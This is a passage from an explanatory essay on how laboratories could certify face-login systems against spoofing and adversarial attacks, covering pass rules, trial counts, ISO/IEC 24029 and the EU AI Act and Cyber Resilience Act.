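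Which product is safest depends on who attacks. Suppose that of 1,000 thieves, 900 can manage only 5 points, 70 can manage 10, 20 can manage 15 and 10 can manage 20, and that each uses the best attack they can manage. About 1 of them would get past P, 12 past Q and 50 past R, so P would be the best choice, although it fails two of the three rules. If all 1,000 could manage 20 points, 120 would get past P, 50 past Q and 60 past R, so Q would be best. The second case becomes more likely once someone publishes or sells instructions for a working attack, because later attackers would not have to develop it themselves.

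The first-success rule has a statistical weakness too. An attack with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no success in 100 independent trials, but only a 5% chance in 300. A laboratory that tests less therefore passes more products. Requiring a fixed number of trials solves this, but the rule then in effect sets a ceiling on the success rate, since 299 trials without a success show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1%.

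A ceiling curve is the best of the three for a login, provided the laboratory compares the ceiling with the upper confidence bound rather than the observed rate. If no attack succeeds, ceilings of 1%, 2%, 4% and 7% require 299, 149, 74 and 42 independent trials per species. Most of the trials therefore use the weakest attacks, whose artefacts are usually the easiest to make. The four comparisons need no correction for multiple testing, because a product above the ceiling at any strength has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and it must pass at every strength. However, a good product could fail by bad luck at any of the four strengths. The ceilings also need a justification, such as the bank's estimate of how many attackers can reach each strength.

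### What to fix before the first attack

The curves of P and R cross between 15 and 20 points, so anyone who chose the strength after seeing the results could decide which one ranked higher. The scheme should therefore specify every tested strength, the highest strength covered and the pass rule before testing begins.

The attack effort also has to be the same for every product. A laboratory that runs 100 attack steps on one matcher and 1,000 on another learns little about which is more robust. For physical attacks, the scheme can fix the evaluators' hours and their access to the product. Evaluators who adapt their artefacts cannot list them in advance, but they can choose the best recipe when time runs out and then measure its success rate with new copies. If they counted attempts from the search, they would overstate the success rate of a recipe chosen because of a few lucky successes.

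Stopping rules matter because a laboratory could otherwise stop testing when the results happen to favor a pass. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time and the limit on the observed rate is 7%. In a fixed test of 150 independent trials, the product has about an 11% chance of passing. If the laboratory may also issue a pass after 50 trials with no more than three successes, the chance of passing at that point is already 25%, and further checks after 100 and 150 trials raise it again. The laboratory can stop early to fail a product that can no longer pass, because this doesn't change the outcome.

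Products must be compared at the same false reject rate, because a stricter login almost always has a better attack curve. The laboratory adjusts each product until the whole login rejects the same share of genuine attempts, for example 5%, by the same people in the same light. It then keeps those settings during the attacks. Different settings can give the same total, because PAD might cause 4 points of the 5% and the matcher 1, or the other way round. The vendor should therefore choose the division beforehand and ship the product with it. If the certification covers only one product, the laboratory should test the shipped settings, because customers will use those, and check that false rejections stay under the limit.

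### What ISO/IEC 24029 adds

ISO and IEC have a separate series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, which is not specific to biometrics.

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of existing methods | Technical report, published March 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods, meaning mathematical proof | International standard, published August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft international standard, dated December 2025 |

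Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) provides background and does not set a pass mark. Part 3 may still change. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and the ISO/IEC status page lists it as under development.

In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) describe formal assessment in three steps: model the network exactly, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A requirement can be "is the variation under this threshold?" or "what is the largest stable domain?" The first corresponds to a limit at one strength, while the second gives a certified radius, from which a tester can draw a whole curve.

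Part 2 requires a defined domain, the set of inputs that a network should handle. Its example for face capture is faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. This describes honest use well, but an attacker can show a half-covered face. A biometric scheme would also have to test whether the login rejects images outside the domain.

ISO/IEC (2025) require developers to set and justify thresholds before a statistical assessment. Developers can measure how far performance drops under a perturbation, the share of test cases that fail, or the probability of a failure. The draft calls sampling approaches that estimate this probability "not sound", meaning that they guarantee nothing, although they can find counterexamples. It also says that they can explore the entire input space, which can only mean sampling from all of it, because a face crop has too many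 possible versions to check each one.

The draft's short clause on adversarial robustness suggests measuring the error rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. Repeating this at several maximum perturbations gives a robustness curve, but the draft does not require one. It names FGSM and PGD as possible attacks without setting a minimum number of steps, so a laboratory could follow the clause by running only FGSM, although Carlini and colleagues advise against using a single-step attack alone. A biometric scheme that cited ISO/IEC 24029 would still need to specify the attacks, their computational effort and the maximum perturbations.

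### Which EU rules apply to a face login?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. An ordinary face login is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 does not provide a legal basis for asking for its robustness curve. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions unlocking a device and gaining access to a service or premises, and the European Commission gives the examples of unlocking a smartphone and logging in to a bank account.

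The exclusion depends on the system's purpose. If the bank ran the same matcher on branch footage to find known fraudsters without their active involvement, that would be remote identification, and Article 15 would apply. Close cases are uncertain because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expected this date shortly before the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act.

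The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to a login. It applies from 11 December 2027 to hardware and software products on the EU market, whether or not they are high-risk AI systems. Manufacturers must assess the risks, provide an appropriate level of security, protect against unauthorised access and release products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act does not set a maximum error rate or name any attack species.

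Under a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for products that are high-risk AI systems should consider adversarial attacks. If such a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary protection, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. It must meet that article's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The recital does not cover an ordinary login, but the manufacturer must still analyse the risks of foreseeable use and would find it hard to justify leaving out a published attack on face recognition.

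The Act also has stricter procedures for "important" products, including biometric readers. The European Union's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) adds authentication software to the technical description of this category. Face login software sold separately is therefore probably an important product. A banking app does not become one just by including such software, because the category depends on a product's core function.

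According to *Product Lists (Annex III & IV)*, a compliance guide from the company Bauer Group, manufacturers in this class may assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise they need an outside assessment, such as an EU type examination, in which an independent "notified body" examines the product's design and samples of the product. Harmonised standards could therefore be the most practical way to bring robustness curves into EU law. If such a standard required a ceiling curve for face logins, vendors would have to produce one in order to assess themselves.

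A robustness curve could also create a legal difficulty for the manufacturer. A measured attack success rate of 5% documents a known weakness, so the manufacturer would have to explain why attackers cannot readily exploit it. Some manufacturers may therefore prefer not to measure robustness, which is a reason to make the test mandatory.

### Objections from vendors and laboratories

Vendors may refuse to hand over their models, which are valuable and would help an attacker if they leaked. The laboratory could instead run its attacks on the vendor's own machine, through an interface that returns distances and gradients but not parameters. It would also need to confirm that the tested model is the one in the shipped product, for example by comparing cryptographic hashes of the files. If the vendor runs the attacks itself, the laboratory should have it attack an undefended model as well, to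 check that the attacks work. A vendor that allows only black-box tests can still get a curve, but the certificate should record that the tests were black-box, because such a curve may look much better than a white-box one.

Physical tests can be far more expensive than digital ones. Attacking 3,000 pairs of faces with 12,000 queries each takes 36 million queries, or ten hours at 1,000 queries a second. The ceiling curve above needs up to 299 independent trials per species. Ideally, that means 299 artefacts copying different people, compared with 15 in FIDO's test, which would be expensive for masks. A scheme could apply the 1% ceiling only to prints and screens and accept a looser one for masks, or it could use a small, cheap first round to eliminate bad products.

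Different laboratories may reach different results, as ISO/IEC already warn about artefact tests. Suppose one laboratory records 6 successes in 150 trials and another records 13. Under FIDO's limit of ten, the same product passes at the first and fails at the second. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the true rate were the same at both laboratories and all trials were independent. Before a scheme introduces a physical curve, several laboratories should test the same products, some with shared artefacts and some with their own, to show how much of the spread comes from chance and how much from how well the artefacts are made. Digital curves are easier to reproduce if the scheme fixes the attack code, the images and the random seeds.

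Publishing a detailed curve might tell criminals which attack to use. A certification body can publish the success rates and attack potentials and keep the attack instructions confidential, but buyers then have to trust its choice of attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act offers a partial model. Under the Act, a notified body needs the manufacturer's agreement to release its evaluation report, except where it has duties to the authorities. Manufacturers must disclose vulnerabilities once they have fixed them, but in justified cases may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. Waiting for a fix before disclosing works less well for a weakness to a new kind of mask, which may take a long time to fix.

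Once a scheme publishes its attacks and ceilings, vendors will tune their products to them. This is useful if it makes the products resist those attacks, but it also makes the curve a worse guide to other attacks. The laboratory can hold back some species and test at strengths between the published ones. A product that accepts 2% of the announced artefacts and 9% of comparable unannounced ones has probably been tuned to the announced ones. Vendors gradually learn about the held-back attacks from their results, so the laboratory has to replace those attacks.

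Software updates pose the hardest problem. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 calls for a new assessment when developers change a network's numerical precision for a particular device. It also calls for regular checks in operation against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. For each release, the vendor could recompute the matcher's digital curve, and the laboratory could present a sample of its stored artefacts again. The laboratory could then repeat the full test only if the results had clearly changed.

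Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer with a type-examination certificate needs additional approval for modifications that may affect conformity, but it must also fix vulnerabilities without delay. If a new mask defeats a bank's face login, the bank will want a retrained detector within a week, before a laboratory could measure a new robustness curve. A certification scheme could allow a short emergency test for such fixes and require the full curve by a fixed date, but the regulator would have to accept the short test as grounds for approval.
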